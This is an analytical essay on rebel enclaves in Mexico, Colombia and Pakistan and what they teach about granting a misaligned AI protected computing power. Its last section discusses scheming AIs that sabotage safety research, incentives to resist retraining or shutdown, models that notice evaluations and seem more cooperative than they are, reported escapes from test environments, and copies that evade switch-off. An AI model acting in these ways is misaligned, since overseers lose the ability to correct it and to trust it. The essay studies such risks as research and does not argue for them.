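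The autonomous municipalities opened schools with local teachers and lessons in Maya languages. They trained health workers and ran clinics. Their courts heard disputes over land, theft and family matters, usually without fees, and often ordered compensation or community work instead of prison. Non-Zapatistas also used these courts, as residents of El Caguán had used the FARC's complaints offices. But the official courts in Chiapas remained open, so non-Zapatistas' choice of the rebel courts is better evidence that they found them useful.

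In August 2003 the EZLN grouped the municipalities under five regional centres called *caracoles* (snails), each with a "good government council" whose members served in rotation. Marcos acknowledged that the group's military command had interfered too much in civilian government. The number of centres rose to twelve in 2019. In November 2023 the EZLN abolished the councils and the municipalities, saying the structure had become a pyramid that separated authorities from villagers. It moved most decisions to local governments in each community, which send representatives to regional assemblies.

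One estimate from 2018 puts the population of the Zapatista areas at 300,000, but many of those people are not Zapatistas. Outsiders have little independent data on whether the schools and clinics perform better than the state's. Zapatista families refuse government aid, and many have left the movement. Before the uprising, some villages had expelled families who opposed the war and divided up their belongings.

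### Violence around the villages

After 1995 paramilitaries did most of the killing. They recruited local supporters of the ruling party and often had help from officials. On 22 December 1997 gunmen killed 45 people at Acteal, most of them women and children. The victims belonged to Las Abejas, a pacifist Catholic group that sympathised with the EZLN's demands. In 2020 the Mexican government formally accepted state responsibility for the massacre.

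In 1998 police and soldiers also raided several autonomous municipalities, and eight villagers and at least one policeman died at El Bosque. *Valoración de la situación y últimos acontecimientos relativos a los derechos humanos*, a report to the United Nations by Frayba, a human rights centre in San Cristóbal, covers further army advances in June and August 1999.

The EZLN did not attack the army in response to the Acteal massacre. It showed similar restraint in May 2014, when members of a rival peasant organisation killed José Luis Solís, a Zapatista teacher, in the village of La Realidad. Zapatistas have, however, taken part in local clashes over land.

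### Why the EZLN did not resume the war

Military weakness explains why the EZLN stopped trying to defeat the army, which had tens of thousands of soldiers in Chiapas. Weakness alone does not explain its restraint, because weak groups can still plant bombs, ambush patrols and kidnap people. In August 1996 the Popular Revolutionary Army, another Mexican guerrilla group that was probably smaller, attacked police and soldiers in several states and killed more than a dozen people. The EZLN publicly refused that group's offer of support.

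The army's ring of posts made movement harder but never sealed the area, as the breakout of December 1994 showed. In 2001 Fox closed the seven posts whose removal the EZLN had demanded, including the one at Guadalupe Tepeyac, and no attacks followed. Because many other posts remained, the closures only partly test whether the ring was preventing attacks.

The EZLN's founders belonged to a clandestine organisation that wanted socialism throughout Mexico, and in 1994 the group called for the president's removal. Its demands later narrowed towards Indigenous autonomy, much of which villages could practise without the government's consent. The FARC, by contrast, still wanted national power while it held El Caguán. But the EZLN's narrower aims may themselves be a result of its weakness, since a group that cannot win has reason to ask for less.

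The timing fits well with the view that the EZLN avoided violence because it depended on public sympathy. *The Zapatista "Social Netwar" in Mexico* (Ronfeldt, Arquilla and colleagues, 1998) describes how a violent insurgency became a nonviolent but disruptive campaign that drew in activists from many countries. These supporters brought money and publicity, and their presence made it politically damaging for the government to assault the villages. A bombing campaign would have driven many of them away. But sympathy for the rebels also restrained the government, so the EZLN's conduct accounts for only part of the peace.

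The EZLN's lack of criminal income is harder to treat as a separate cause, because the group was poor partly by choice. Drugs and weapons were already passing through Chiapas in the 1980s, so it could have taxed traffickers. But its parent organisation had rejected the robberies and kidnappings of other guerrillas in the 1970s, and Zapatista communities ban drugs. Poverty limited what the EZLN could buy, and its commanders had no drug business to protect.

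The villages' say over war and peace may have mattered as much as any of these. Marcos sought the approval of community assemblies before the uprising and consulted them again in 1994. The villagers who voted would have suffered most of the harm from a new war.

The evidence cannot show how much limited aims, public sympathy and the lack of criminal money each contributed to the peace, because all three were present soon after the ceasefire and have largely persisted. Legal protection under the Law for Dialogue cannot be the main cause, because the EZLN stopped fighting fourteen months before the law existed and did not start again after the talks ended. The law may still have helped by sparing the leaders a choice between prison and a return to war.

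### Cartels, land disputes and the threats of 2026

From about 2021 the Sinaloa and Jalisco cartels fought over smuggling routes in Chiapas, a conflict that did not directly involve the EZLN. The cartels extorted residents, forced some to join them and blocked roads, and in July 2024 several hundred people fled to Guatemala. When the EZLN reorganised in November 2023, it closed its regional centres to outside visitors and said that rival cartels controlled or were disputing San Cristóbal, Comitán, Las Margaritas and Palenque. A new state government sent a special police force against the cartels in December 2024 and reported a sharp fall in homicides the following year.

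The EZLN's most detailed complaints in late 2026 are about the authorities and its neighbours. In La Culebra, a village in Ocosingo, local leaders jailed four Zapatista men on 21 September for refusing to enrol their children in the official school, according to Enlace Zapatista's *Asamblea de Colectivos de Gobiernos Autónomos Zapatistas* (2026), a statement on the group's website. The leaders later fined sixteen women for reporting the dispute to the autonomous authorities. The statement attributes the pressure to a federal programme that gives more money to schools with more pupils.

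*EZLN Says the Three Levels of Government Are Trying to Prevent It* (Henríquez, 2026) reports that the group also accused the same leaders of threatening to jail anyone who used the Zapatistas' shop or clinic. The group accused the National Guard, police and a landowner of destroying crops and property on "recovered" land along the route of a planned highway from San Cristóbal to Palenque. The EZLN calls its opponents in La Culebra the "Cartel of Mario Delgado", after the federal education secretary, but this is a political insult and not evidence of drug trafficking. *EZLN llega a CdMx y denuncia agresiones en sus tierras* (Oropeza Alvarez, 2026) reports that Frayba documented an escalation of land invasions and eviction threats.

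At the end of November, 1,551 Zapatistas travelled to Mexico City to meet families searching for disappeared relatives. More than 670 organisations, collectives and individual supporters had helped to fund and receive them, according to El Salto's *El movimiento zapatista organiza su gira a la Ciudad de México* (2026), so the group still had wide public sympathy. Marcos, now a captain, stayed in Chiapas in case the authorities moved against the villages.

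Before the delegation left, Subcomandante Moisés, the EZLN's spokesman, gave the government until 1 December to remove the highway machinery and stop the land invasions. Cuarto Poder's *Marcos no viajó a la CDMX, aclara subcomandante Moisés* quotes him threatening mayhem if the government did not comply, though he did not say this meant armed attacks. He also said the group had held back for almost 33 years because it wanted dialogue. *EZLN's Freedom to Demonstrate Is Guaranteed, Sheinbaum Says* (Rojas Gómez, 2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum gave that guarantee on 1 December, while the delegates were in the capital.

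## What separates the enclaves that brought restraint from those that did not

Most groups that showed restraint in an enclave had stopped fighting, or decided to, before the government granted it. This pattern fits more cases than any other, but it has exceptions, and it often coincides with clearer rules and a stronger army. The table covers the main enclaves in Colombia, Pakistan and Mexico, and leaves out truces that ceded no particular area.

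| Enclave | Size | Purpose | Ceasefire | Verification | End date | Main income | Conduct inside and outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Colombian groups, 1989–97 | Camps; city districts in one case | Disarmament | By at least two groups | Foreign witnesses for four | Took 16 days to a year | State supplies for some | Gathered and gave up weapons | All disarmed |
| Cartagena del Chairá, 1997 | 13,161 km² | Release of 70 soldiers | No | Foreign mediator | Lasted 32 days | Coca taxes, ransom | Freed the soldiers; war went on elsewhere | Captives home, no talks |
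| El Caguán, 1998–2002 | 42,139 km² | Talks | No | Promised, never delivered | 90 days, extended 11 times | Coca taxes, ransom | Governed, held hostages, killed suspects; war went on outside | No agreement; army returned |
| Shakai, 2004 | No boundary | End attacks on the army | Yes | None | None | Foreign fighters, state payments | Kept sheltering foreigners | Failed within weeks |
| Sararogha, 2005 | No boundary | End attacks on the army | Yes | Tribal elders | None | Local taxes | Ran training camps; attacks resumed after five months | Open war by 2007 |
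| North Waziristan, 2006–07 | One district, mainly Miramshah | End attacks on the army and in Afghanistan | Yes | Local committee | None | Local taxes | Punished residents; spared the army; fought in Afghanistan | Failed after ten months; renewed in 2008 |
| Wana, from 2007 | No boundary | Expel Uzbek fighters | Yes | None from outside | None | Unclear | Kept out of the war on Pakistan; fought in Afghanistan | Nazir kept his agreements |
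| Swat, 2009 | No boundary | Islamic courts in return for peace | Separate Taliban truce | None | None | Gifts, seized property | Stayed armed; took over Buner | War after ten weeks |
| Santa Fe de Ralito, from 2004 | 368 km² | Talks and disarmament | Declared, often broken | OAS mission | Initially December 2004 | Cocaine | Sheltered from arrest; killed and kidnapped outside | Most disarmed; drug trade survived |
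| FARC zones, 2017 | 26 small sites | Disarmament | Two-sided | UN with both parties | 180 days | Coca taxes until then | Mostly minor breaches | Disarmed, apart from factions |
| Putumayo, 2026 | One camp, 99 fighters | Disarmament, training | By the group only | Joint body with the OAS | Ten months | Coca, illegal mining | Disarmed on arrival; later reports of disorder | State ordered early closure |
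| Chiapas, since 1994 | No lasting boundary | Talks | Yes | None in practice | None | Farming, sympathisers | Ran schools and courts; no return to war | Still armed, still at peace |

### Five explanations and the cases against them

A group's prior intention is hard to observe, and inferring it from the outcome makes the explanation circular. A fairer test is how the group behaved before it had the enclave. The M-19 had declared a nationwide ceasefire, the EZLN had stopped fighting in January 1994, and the FARC held back from most attacks for two years before it entered the 2017 zones. By contrast, the FARC was still at war when it got its enclave in 1998. But the militants in North Waziristan also stopped shooting ten weeks before they signed, and within a year they were fighting the army again. The AUC declared a ceasefire 17 months before it got Ralito but kept killing people.

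Intentions can also change during talks. Clayton and colleagues report that in the secret talks of 2012 the FARC refused to put disarmament on the agenda, and the government's delegation prepared to leave Cuba. The FARC accepted the item only when it was called "laying down of arms". The group disarmed five years later, but a government that had judged it by its position in spring 2012 would have turned it away.

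Negotiators have more control over an enclave's design than over the other factors that might explain restraint. The 2017 zones had nearly all the rules that El Caguán lacked, and the FARC disarmed. Chiapas is an exception, since it had almost no design. Another is the zone of MIR-COAR, an armed group in Medellín. Fundación Ideas para la Paz lists this zone as the city's north-eastern and north-western districts, where the government suspended arrest warrants in January 1997. The group disarmed that July, and the list records no international presence. Ralito had a boundary, an expiry date and a foreign mission, but AUC commanders still ran a drug business and allegedly ordered a murder. Good rules may well have helped in 2017, but across the cases they were neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint.

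The state's ability to retake the area fits only some of the cases. It fits the restraint in Chiapas, where the army overran the neutral areas in 1995 with little fighting, and the lack of restraint in South Waziristan, where the army had just failed to retake the area. It does not fit the last months of El Caguán, when the FARC hijacked an airliner even though Colombia's army was strong enough by February 2002 to move in within hours. Nor does it fit Mingora, which Pakistan's army retook in about a month once it tried. The FARC and the militants in Mingora had both seen the state tolerate earlier breaches, so they had more reason to doubt its will than its strength. Wana does not fit either, because Nazir kept his agreements there although the state had never controlled the area.

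Outside income cannot explain why the FARC behaved differently in 1998 and 2017, because cocaine funded it in both periods. Fazlullah's movement, funded partly by jewellery his listeners donated, was much poorer than the FARC, yet three deals with it failed. Who provides the money probably matters more. The EZLN's sympathisers would have abandoned it if it had begun a bombing campaign, whereas the foreigners who paid for shelter in Waziristan wanted to keep fighting.

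A deal signed by people without fighters is weak, as Sufi Muhammad's was in Swat. But involving the commanders did not secure restraint either. Baitullah Mehsud signed the Sararogha agreement himself, Fazlullah's own aides signed in May 2008, and Marulanda met Pastrana in person. In Clayton and colleagues' nine case studies, ceasefires were generally easier to arrange with a single, centralised armed group. The FARC was such a group both times, so its cohesion made it able to keep its promises but did not make it willing to.

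The two FARC cases are the most useful pair to compare because the organisation, its income and its chain of command were broadly the same in both. Clayton and colleagues give the FARC's own account, based partly on an interview with Julián Gallo, a former FARC commander and negotiator. He says both sides went to El Caguán expecting to win the war and to Havana convinced that they could not. This account is retrospective and rather flattering to a group that had lost so much ground, but it fits the record of each side's conduct better than an explanation based on income or leadership does. The rules also changed between the two cases, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the military balance from the effect of the rules.

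### A model of when a group keeps the terms

A simple model shows how these explanations interact. Suppose a group gains b in safety, taxes and recognition in every period it holds the enclave. It values each period at a fraction d of the one before. If it breaks the terms, it gains g at once, for instance from a ransom, but it loses the enclave with probability q.

The future benefits of holding the enclave are worth bd + bd² + bd³ and so on, which adds up to b·d/(1−d). Breaking the terms puts that sum at risk with probability q. The group therefore complies if

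q·b·d/(1−d) ≥ g.

With b = 1 and d = 0.9, the enclave's future value is 9. If g is 3, the group breaks the terms when q is 0.2, because the expected loss is 1.8, and complies when q is 0.5, because the expected loss is 4.5. The two sides of the formula are equal when q is one third.

The explanations affect different parts of the formula. Intention and income mostly determine g: the EZLN had little to gain from kidnapping, and Nazir had little to gain from fighting Pakistan. d is low for leaders who expect to die or lose control soon. State strength and verification both affect q, which is the chance that someone proves a breach multiplied by the chance that the government then acts on it. Monitors raise only the first chance. In El Caguán everyone knew about the hostages, but Pastrana still renewed the zone.

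Governments hesitate to close an enclave because doing so can mean returning to war, so a smaller penalty that they are more likely to impose may deter more. Suppose an enclave is worth 9 to the insurgents. If the government would close all of it after only one breach in five, the expected loss from a breach is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. If it would instead take back half after four breaches in five, the expected loss is 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6, which is enough to secure compliance. Colombia used a similar approach during the Havana talks. According to Clayton and colleagues, President Santos suspended air strikes in March 2015, and when the FARC killed eleven soldiers in April, he resumed them but kept negotiating. The penalty had a drawback, because after an operation in May killed 26 FARC members, the group suspended its ceasefire for two months. But the talks continued, and after a joint agreement in July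 the fighting almost stopped.

In the model, an unreliable government also weakens a group's incentive to obey the terms. If q stays at 0.5 but a group that obeys every term still loses its enclave with probability 0.1 each period, its future in the enclave is worth about 4.7 instead of 9, and breaking the terms adds only 0.4 to the risk of losing it. The expected loss from breaking the terms falls to about 1.9, so the group breaks them. By this logic, Colombia's decision to close the Putumayo camp early weakened the incentives of groups that had not yet gathered anywhere.

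A fixed closing date has a similar drawback. With three periods left, the enclave is worth only 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4, so a breach that gains 3 would pay off even if closure were certain to follow. Deadlines therefore need either something valuable afterwards, such as an amnesty or a legal political party, or an early handover of weapons that makes a late breach less profitable, and the 2017 agreement had both.

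### Why the threat weakens over time

The chance of losing the enclave, q, can fall over time. A group that holds an area for a year can store weapons, mine the approaches, recruit, and kill the elders or officials who would have reported on it, so the army would lose more men retaking it. Meanwhile, the president who granted the enclave has tied his reputation to the talks. In the example, a group that complied in the first months has reason to stop complying once q drops below one third.

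A patient group may hold back for that reason. Suppose q is 0.25 now and will be zero from the next period on. The formula predicts a breach, since 0.25 × 9 is 2.25, which is less than g. But a group that sees the change coming knows that the enclave will soon be worth 4 a period, because it can then take both b and g without risk. A breach now would carry an expected loss of 0.25 × 36 = 9, so the group waits. Several quiet months can therefore mean either that a group accepts the terms or that it is waiting until it can safely ignore them.

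Political scientists study this form of the commitment problem as a problem of shifting power. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that the problem is worse when the concession is itself a source of military power, such as strategic territory. An enclave is a clear example. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of bargaining failure that scholars had treated separately.

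Suppose the government and a group dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. If the government attacks today, it expects to win 70, or 60 after its losses. If it waits a year while the group digs in, it expects to win only 40, or 30 after its losses. Even if peace next year let the government keep the full 20 that the two sides would save by not fighting, it would end up with 50, which is less than the 60 it expects from attacking now. It therefore attacks, although both sides would have gained from a settlement they could trust. A bargain would have been possible if waiting had reduced the government's expected winnings by less than 20.

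This theory predicts Pakistan's difficulties better than Colombia's. In El Caguán the FARC dug in, but the army outside the zone grew faster, so the FARC's relative position was declining and it should have been in a hurry to settle. But the theory depends on what the parties expect, and FARC commanders probably misread the trend after their victories of the late 1990s.

Staniland (2024), in *Armed groups, ceasefires, and surprises*, describes the same uncertainty from the group's side. A group that seems beaten may keep its weapons during a lull because it is building new capabilities, waiting for the government to weaken, or hoping for a change abroad. His main example of a group building capabilities is Hamas, which signalled restraint for years before its attack of 7 October 2023. States do this too, and Sri Lanka's security forces came out of the ceasefire that began in 2002 with a new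 theory of how to win and the means to carry it out. Staniland adds that waiting often fails, and that the Indian state has nearly always been willing to wait longer than the separatists it faces.

### What cross-national research finds

Researchers have far better measures of whether ceasefires reduce violence than of whether they help groups regroup. The main source is the Civil Conflict Ceasefire dataset, and summaries by the institutions behind it differ in emphasis. *Does ‘ceasefire’ still have any real meaning?*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), says most ceasefires in its data belong to a peace process that aims to end the conflict. *Why conflict parties cease fighting*, a summary of the research from Switzerland's ETH Board, says parties often use ceasefires for aims incompatible with a peaceful resolution. Both can be right, because a group can attend peace talks and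 still want a military advantage from the pause.

*Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model of weekly battle deaths in 170 countries from 1989 to 2018 to classify each week as having no violence, stable violence or intensified violence. In the first five weeks of a ceasefire, a country with stable violence was about 3.5 times more likely to move to no violence. For an average country, the coefficients imply a rise from roughly 0.9 to 3 percent a week. The chance of a move to intensified violence also rose, from about 0.25 to 0.4 percent, but in most weeks stable violence continued.

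Williams and colleagues found that violence tended to get worse in the two weeks before a ceasefire, perhaps because each side was trying to improve its position before the front lines were fixed. A government that announces an enclave weeks in advance could prompt the same behaviour. But the study excluded local ceasefires, so its figures do not measure what happens when the state stops fighting in only one district.

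The type of ceasefire seems to matter a great deal. Yamada compared three types: simple promises to stop fighting, ceasefires with a way to check compliance, and definitive ceasefires, which also provide for disarmament or for merging the two armies. Three-quarters of the 1,890 agreements between pairs of opponents in her sample are simple promises. In the year after a definitive ceasefire, battles between state and rebels fell by about 72 percent and all violent events by about 62 percent. She found no clear fall in either after the other two types. Fighting between non-state groups rose by about 27 percent after simple promises, much as it did in parts of Colombia under Petro.

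Only 119 agreements are classed as definitive, and the result for all ceasefires together depends on the method. Yamada estimates that battles fell by 12 percent in one model, which could be due to chance, and by 28 percent in another, which is probably not due to chance.

Clayton and Sticher similarly find that written ceasefires between 1990 and 2019 lasted longer when they included compliance or disarmament terms. If a single battle death counts as failure, almost 70 percent of simple cessations of hostilities had failed within three months, compared with about half of ceasefires with compliance terms and 30 percent of definitive ceasefires. Braithwaite and Butcher (2023), who study African states from 1990 to 2015, argue that ceasefires also break down faster when wider opposition to the government changes the balance of power between it and the rebels.

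Rosvold and co-authors, in the Journal of Peace Research, try to test the regrouping argument by examining ceasefires that rebels declare after natural disasters. They compare disasters inside the conflict zone with disasters elsewhere in the same country, to contrast groups that were hit with groups that were not. Rebels were more likely to declare a ceasefire immediately after a disaster. The researchers suggest that a damaged group wants time to rebuild its forces, or that a group providing services needs to keep public support. The effect was strongest where rebels ran education services, which supports the second explanation at least as well as the first.

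These studies count deaths, violent events and declarations, not recruits or weapons. Evidence on rearmament therefore has to come from case histories, which often treat it briefly. In *Shadow orders*, a Leiden doctoral thesis, Bastrup-Birk (2026) writes that El Caguán gave FARC units an opportunity to reconstitute. That is likely true, but the thesis does not compare the FARC's growth with how much it would have grown without the zone. On present evidence, pauses sometimes help groups rebuild, but how often is unknown.

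### Strict terms and willing groups

Groups that are ready to stop fighting are more likely to accept monitors, lists of names and a date for handing in weapons. Strict terms may therefore appear to cause a peace that would have come anyway. For example, Yamada's definitive ceasefires often come with a peace agreement, and settling the dispute is itself a reason to stop fighting.

The bias can be large. In a hypothetical set of 100 groups, 40 are ready to stop fighting, and the terms have no effect. Ready groups keep the peace in 90 percent of cases and the others in 20 percent. All 40 ready groups accept strict terms, along with 10 of the others. Of the 50 enclaves with strict terms, 38 then succeed, or 76 percent. Of the 50 with loose terms, 10 succeed, or 20 percent. A researcher who saw only the terms and outcomes would find a gap of 56 percentage points and might credit it to good design.

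Selection can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Clayton and colleagues found in *Costs and Cover* that parties tend to agree to ceasefires when violence is intense, so the hardest wars may contribute many of the loose, early arrangements and make them look worse than they are. Yamada's controls for the length of the war and the number of armed groups remove part of this problem, but they cannot account for a commander's private decision to stop fighting.

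None of these enclaves provides the best evidence, which would come from comparing similar groups that received different terms for reasons unrelated to their readiness. The 2017 zones come closest to showing the problem, because violence began to decline before the fighters arrived.

Strict terms can be useful even if they change nobody's behaviour, because a group's response shows something about its intentions. The government was encouraged when the FARC agreed in 2012, for the first time, to discuss its weapons. But accepting terms is informative only if a group that means to go on fighting would lose something by doing so. The state learned fairly little from the small contingent that the CNEB sent to Putumayo, because such a group would have lost little by sending it.

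Strict terms can also exclude groups that would have behaved well without them. The EZLN has never agreed to disarm. If the Mexican government had made disarmament a condition of its restraint in 1995, it would probably have had either no arrangement or a longer war. With a weak group that has limited aims, a loose arrangement is less risky and may be the only one available.

### What a broken deal is worth

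Some defenders of failed enclaves argue that the failures were useful because they showed the public and foreign governments what the insurgents wanted, and made it easier to use force. Swat is the strongest case, since public support for peace deals with extremists fell sharply within months. In Colombia, the end of El Caguán left the FARC with few foreign defenders. According to Bastrup-Birk, Uribe then adopted a much more aggressive strategy, assuming that the FARC would make concessions only once it was losing. That strategy did not defeat the group, but it weakened its cohesion and helped lead to the talks that succeeded.

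The safer design of 2016 and 2017 also owes a good deal to what the government learned from the failure of 2002. Clayton and colleagues report that Santos personally assured military leaders that there would be no demilitarised zone, and that he refused a two-sided ceasefire until the end. He said in 2014 that he did not want history to remember him as "another president who was naive and stupid".

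The same lesson can make peace harder to reach. In Clayton and colleagues' case studies, a manipulated or failed ceasefire generally made the parties more resistant to another one. In Myanmar, several armed groups refused to sign a nationwide ceasefire after decades of truces without political progress. In the Philippines, where earlier truces had worked, the government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front could restore their ceasefire after each outbreak of violence. A government that grants an enclave expecting it to fail should consider that the failure may prevent later deals.

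How much people learn from a broken deal depends on what they already knew. Suppose a government thinks a group is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Suppose also that sincere groups break 20 percent of their deals, because they lose control of some fighters, and insincere ones break 90 percent. After one broken deal, the chance that the group is sincere falls from 50 to about 18 percent, and after a second it falls to about 5 percent. The Swat accord of 2009 was the third with Fazlullah's movement in two years, so officials can have learned little from its failure. The public learned more, because it had paid less attention to the earlier accords.

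Residents suffer for much of this information, as the people of Buner and Swat did in 2009. In El Caguán the overall effect on residents is less clear, because Pérez-Cardona finds that households inside the zone did better on several measures than their neighbours outside it. But they also had to live with the FARC's killings and then the army's suspicion.

A government could reduce this harm by learning from smaller concessions. The concession in Cartagena del Chairá had tested a single promise in about a month. Pastrana would have learned a good deal about how the FARC treated residents if, before withdrawing from five municipalities, he had run a trial in one, with police still in the town and monitors publishing their findings.

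## What the record says about granting an AI protected computing power

An AI system needs chips and electricity, and people own the chips and the power stations. Several legal scholars and safety researchers have asked whether people could secure the cooperation of a *misaligned* system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, by giving it resources of its own in return. The form of this idea that most resembles an enclave is *protected computing power*, hardware that people promise not to switch off, search or reclaim.

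### Who has proposed what

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A draft was circulating by August 2024, when Barnett (2024) posted its abstract and wrote that it matched many of his own views.

In one game theory model, a company owns a partly misaligned AI. The company would gain by retraining or replacing the AI, which can pursue its goals only if it prevents that. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

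The proposed remedy is trade in small amounts. A person might give an AI some computing power to use as it wished, and the AI might invent a vaccine in exchange. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, but it could not enforce a general promise not to attack, because there might be no court left after a breach. Each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades peace has been worth more than a successful attack.

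That total gives distant trades the same weight as the next one. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only for very patient parties. If each side values every trade at a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1−d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. At 0.999, the series is worth 3,000. Larger or more frequent trades would make the condition easier to meet, but a system that expects its developer to replace it within a year will anticipate few trades.

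*Making deals with early schemers*, published by Redwood Research in June 2025 and written by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, proposes a deal for systems in that position. The paper defines an early schemer as an AI that works against its developers but has less than a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. The AI would stop sabotaging safety research, demonstrate how it is dangerous and report security weaknesses it knows about. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI and the trustees could then spend it on any harmless purpose, including computing power for the AI to think about its own values or run copies of itself.

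Other researchers have mostly argued about which bargains people could keep. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, argues for deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon over deals that rely on people's long-term promises. Buck (2025), one of Stastny's co-authors, concedes in the note *Linkpost* that AIs powerful enough to take over probably would not accept such a deal.

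None of these authors proposes hardware that nobody may search. The table compares their arrangements with a basic right against shutdown, which Salib and Goldstein consider and reject.

| Arrangement | What the AI receives | Can people switch it off? | Can people inspect it? | Can people take the resources back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic right against shutdown | Protection from shutdown, deletion and retraining | No | Not specified | Yes, the owner could give nearly all its computers to a successor |
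| Contract and property rights | Earnings, which could include computing power | The AI could sue for damage | Yes, regulators could require logs of computing use and copies of the model | Through legal penalties, or by overriding the rights in an emergency |
| Deal with an early schemer | Money held by a foundation | No promise against it | Yes, with stored records and later tools | The foundation withholds payment if the AI broke the deal |

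### Why a promise not to switch it off is weak

Salib and Goldstein's case against the basic right also applies to protected computing power. Such a right moves value from people to the AI without creating any. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so the total must exceed 4,000. A division is possible if an unopposed attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth only 3,999.

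People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, and an AI that foresaw this would gain little from the promise. If people expected the AI to become stronger, they would have a reason to act before that happened. Fearon and Powell describe this commitment problem between states and rebels. Redwood Research, which also draws on Fearon, calls people's difficulty in making credible promises the central bottleneck.

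Part of this objection might not apply to a promise of hardware if the AI earned the hardware through work that people valued more than the hardware itself. But people would still give something up every day by keeping their promises not to search or reclaim it, and they would get nothing further in return.

### Ceding what the other side does not hold

Most of the governments that granted enclaves had little or no control over the land they gave up, so much of what happened there would probably have happened anyway.

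An AI company would be handing over chips that it owns and could use for something else, so whatever the AI did with them would result from the grant much more clearly than the FARC's conduct resulted from the zone. This makes the grant a bigger concession than most enclaves were. But the company has more control over the size of the grant, since it can start with one rack of machines, whereas Pastrana was bargaining over five municipalities.

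The AI's nearest equivalent to handing in rifles at the end is disclosing information, such as the security weaknesses in Redwood Research's proposal. The FARC's 2017 disclosure of its arms caches is a fair parallel, since it was valuable even though nobody could tell at the time how much it left out.

### Taking the hardware back

A government has to send soldiers to retake an enclave, but a company can retake computing power by cutting the electricity. No army in these cases had a comparable option. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

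Governments seldom lacked the ability to act fast, however. Pastrana could have closed the El Caguán zone in an evening, but he kept renewing it. A company that depended on an AI for revenue or safety research would also have reasons to overlook a breach. In the previous section's model, q is the chance that a group loses its enclave if it commits a breach. A faster off switch does little to raise q if nobody proves the breach or wants to act on it.

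Events in 2026 suggest that organisations will stop valuable work after a serious incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its models broke out of a test environment in July, and that its largest planned training runs were still on hold in mid-August. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident and could resume most testing about two months later. But both incidents were conspicuous, and neither organisation had promised the models anything. Stopping would be harder if it meant breaking a promise to an AI that was also doing useful work, particularly over something minor.

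Salib and Goldstein see little danger in granting AIs rights too early, because they expect people to unite against those rights if AIs do something frightening. The enclaves support only half of this argument. Pastrana and Pakistan's government both eventually acted, but only after letting a long series of smaller breaches pass.

A fast switch also makes the promise less valuable to the AI, since the company can break it in under a minute. The AI would be in much the same position as the disarmed fighters in Putumayo. A company could make its promise harder to break by placing the chips out of its own reach, but it would lose the ability to shut them off quickly, which is its main advantage over Pastrana. Redwood Research's foundation is a better compromise because it protects the payment and leaves the machines under the developer's control.

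Copying also makes an AI harder to switch off, because cutting power to one building does not stop copies running elsewhere. Control over the hardware is therefore most useful when the company knows where every copy is.

### Checking what happens inside

Of the terms an AI might be granted, the record least supports a promise not to search its protected computing power. UN monitors were present at the FARC's camps in 2017. El Caguán had none, and the government and the FARC argued about the FARC's conduct there until the last day.

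Without reading the AI's work, the company could measure its electricity use and the data going in and out, much as monitors at a camp gate could count people and rifles. But these measurements would not show whether the AI was studying its own values or planning an attack. Salib and Goldstein go further and suggest that AIs might have to log which tasks they used computing power for and hand over copies of themselves, as public companies disclose their accounts. The AI would then have little privacy in how it used the computing power it owned.

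Today's AI systems are getting harder to oversee, even where nobody has promised to leave them unmonitored. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves, but O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that some models can use this awareness to appear less capable or more cooperative than they are. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect as models improve.

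The most useful pattern in the enclave cases is that groups that showed restraint had usually begun to do so before they received any territory. A developer can learn much less from an AI's good conduct before a grant if the AI suspects that it is being tested. The same applies to its conduct during a small trial grant.

Developers have tools that no government had in talks with insurgents. They can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times, store it, and examine it years later with better instruments. Redwood Research's proposal to judge later whether the AI kept its word relies on this. Waiting would not suit an AI that wanted its reward now. The later judgment also requires full records, which the developer could not keep if it had promised not to search the AI's protected computing power.

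It may be worth offering an AI privacy for a single decision. A comment on the Alignment Forum version of *Making deals with early schemers* suggests letting an AI consider an offer in a demonstrably private scratchpad, because it might otherwise avoid even thinking about a confession. This resembles the safe passage that governments gave to negotiators, and it would give the AI far fewer resources than a private data centre would.

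### Growth inside the enclave

Unlike the FARC at El Caguán, an AI could not recruit, and its hardware would limit how many copies it could run. A grantor who fixed the number of chips would therefore cap the number of copies, whereas no government could cap the size of a guerrilla army living among civilians.

The limit on chips restricts the AI less than it seems to, because better software gets more out of each chip. Suppose improvements triple what a chip can do each year. After two years, an enclave of 1,000 chips would do the work of 9,000 of the original chips, with no new hardware. If people outside had a million chips and the same improvements, the enclave's share would stay at about a tenth of a percent. That share would grow only if the AI found improvements that it kept to itself or bought more hardware with its earnings.

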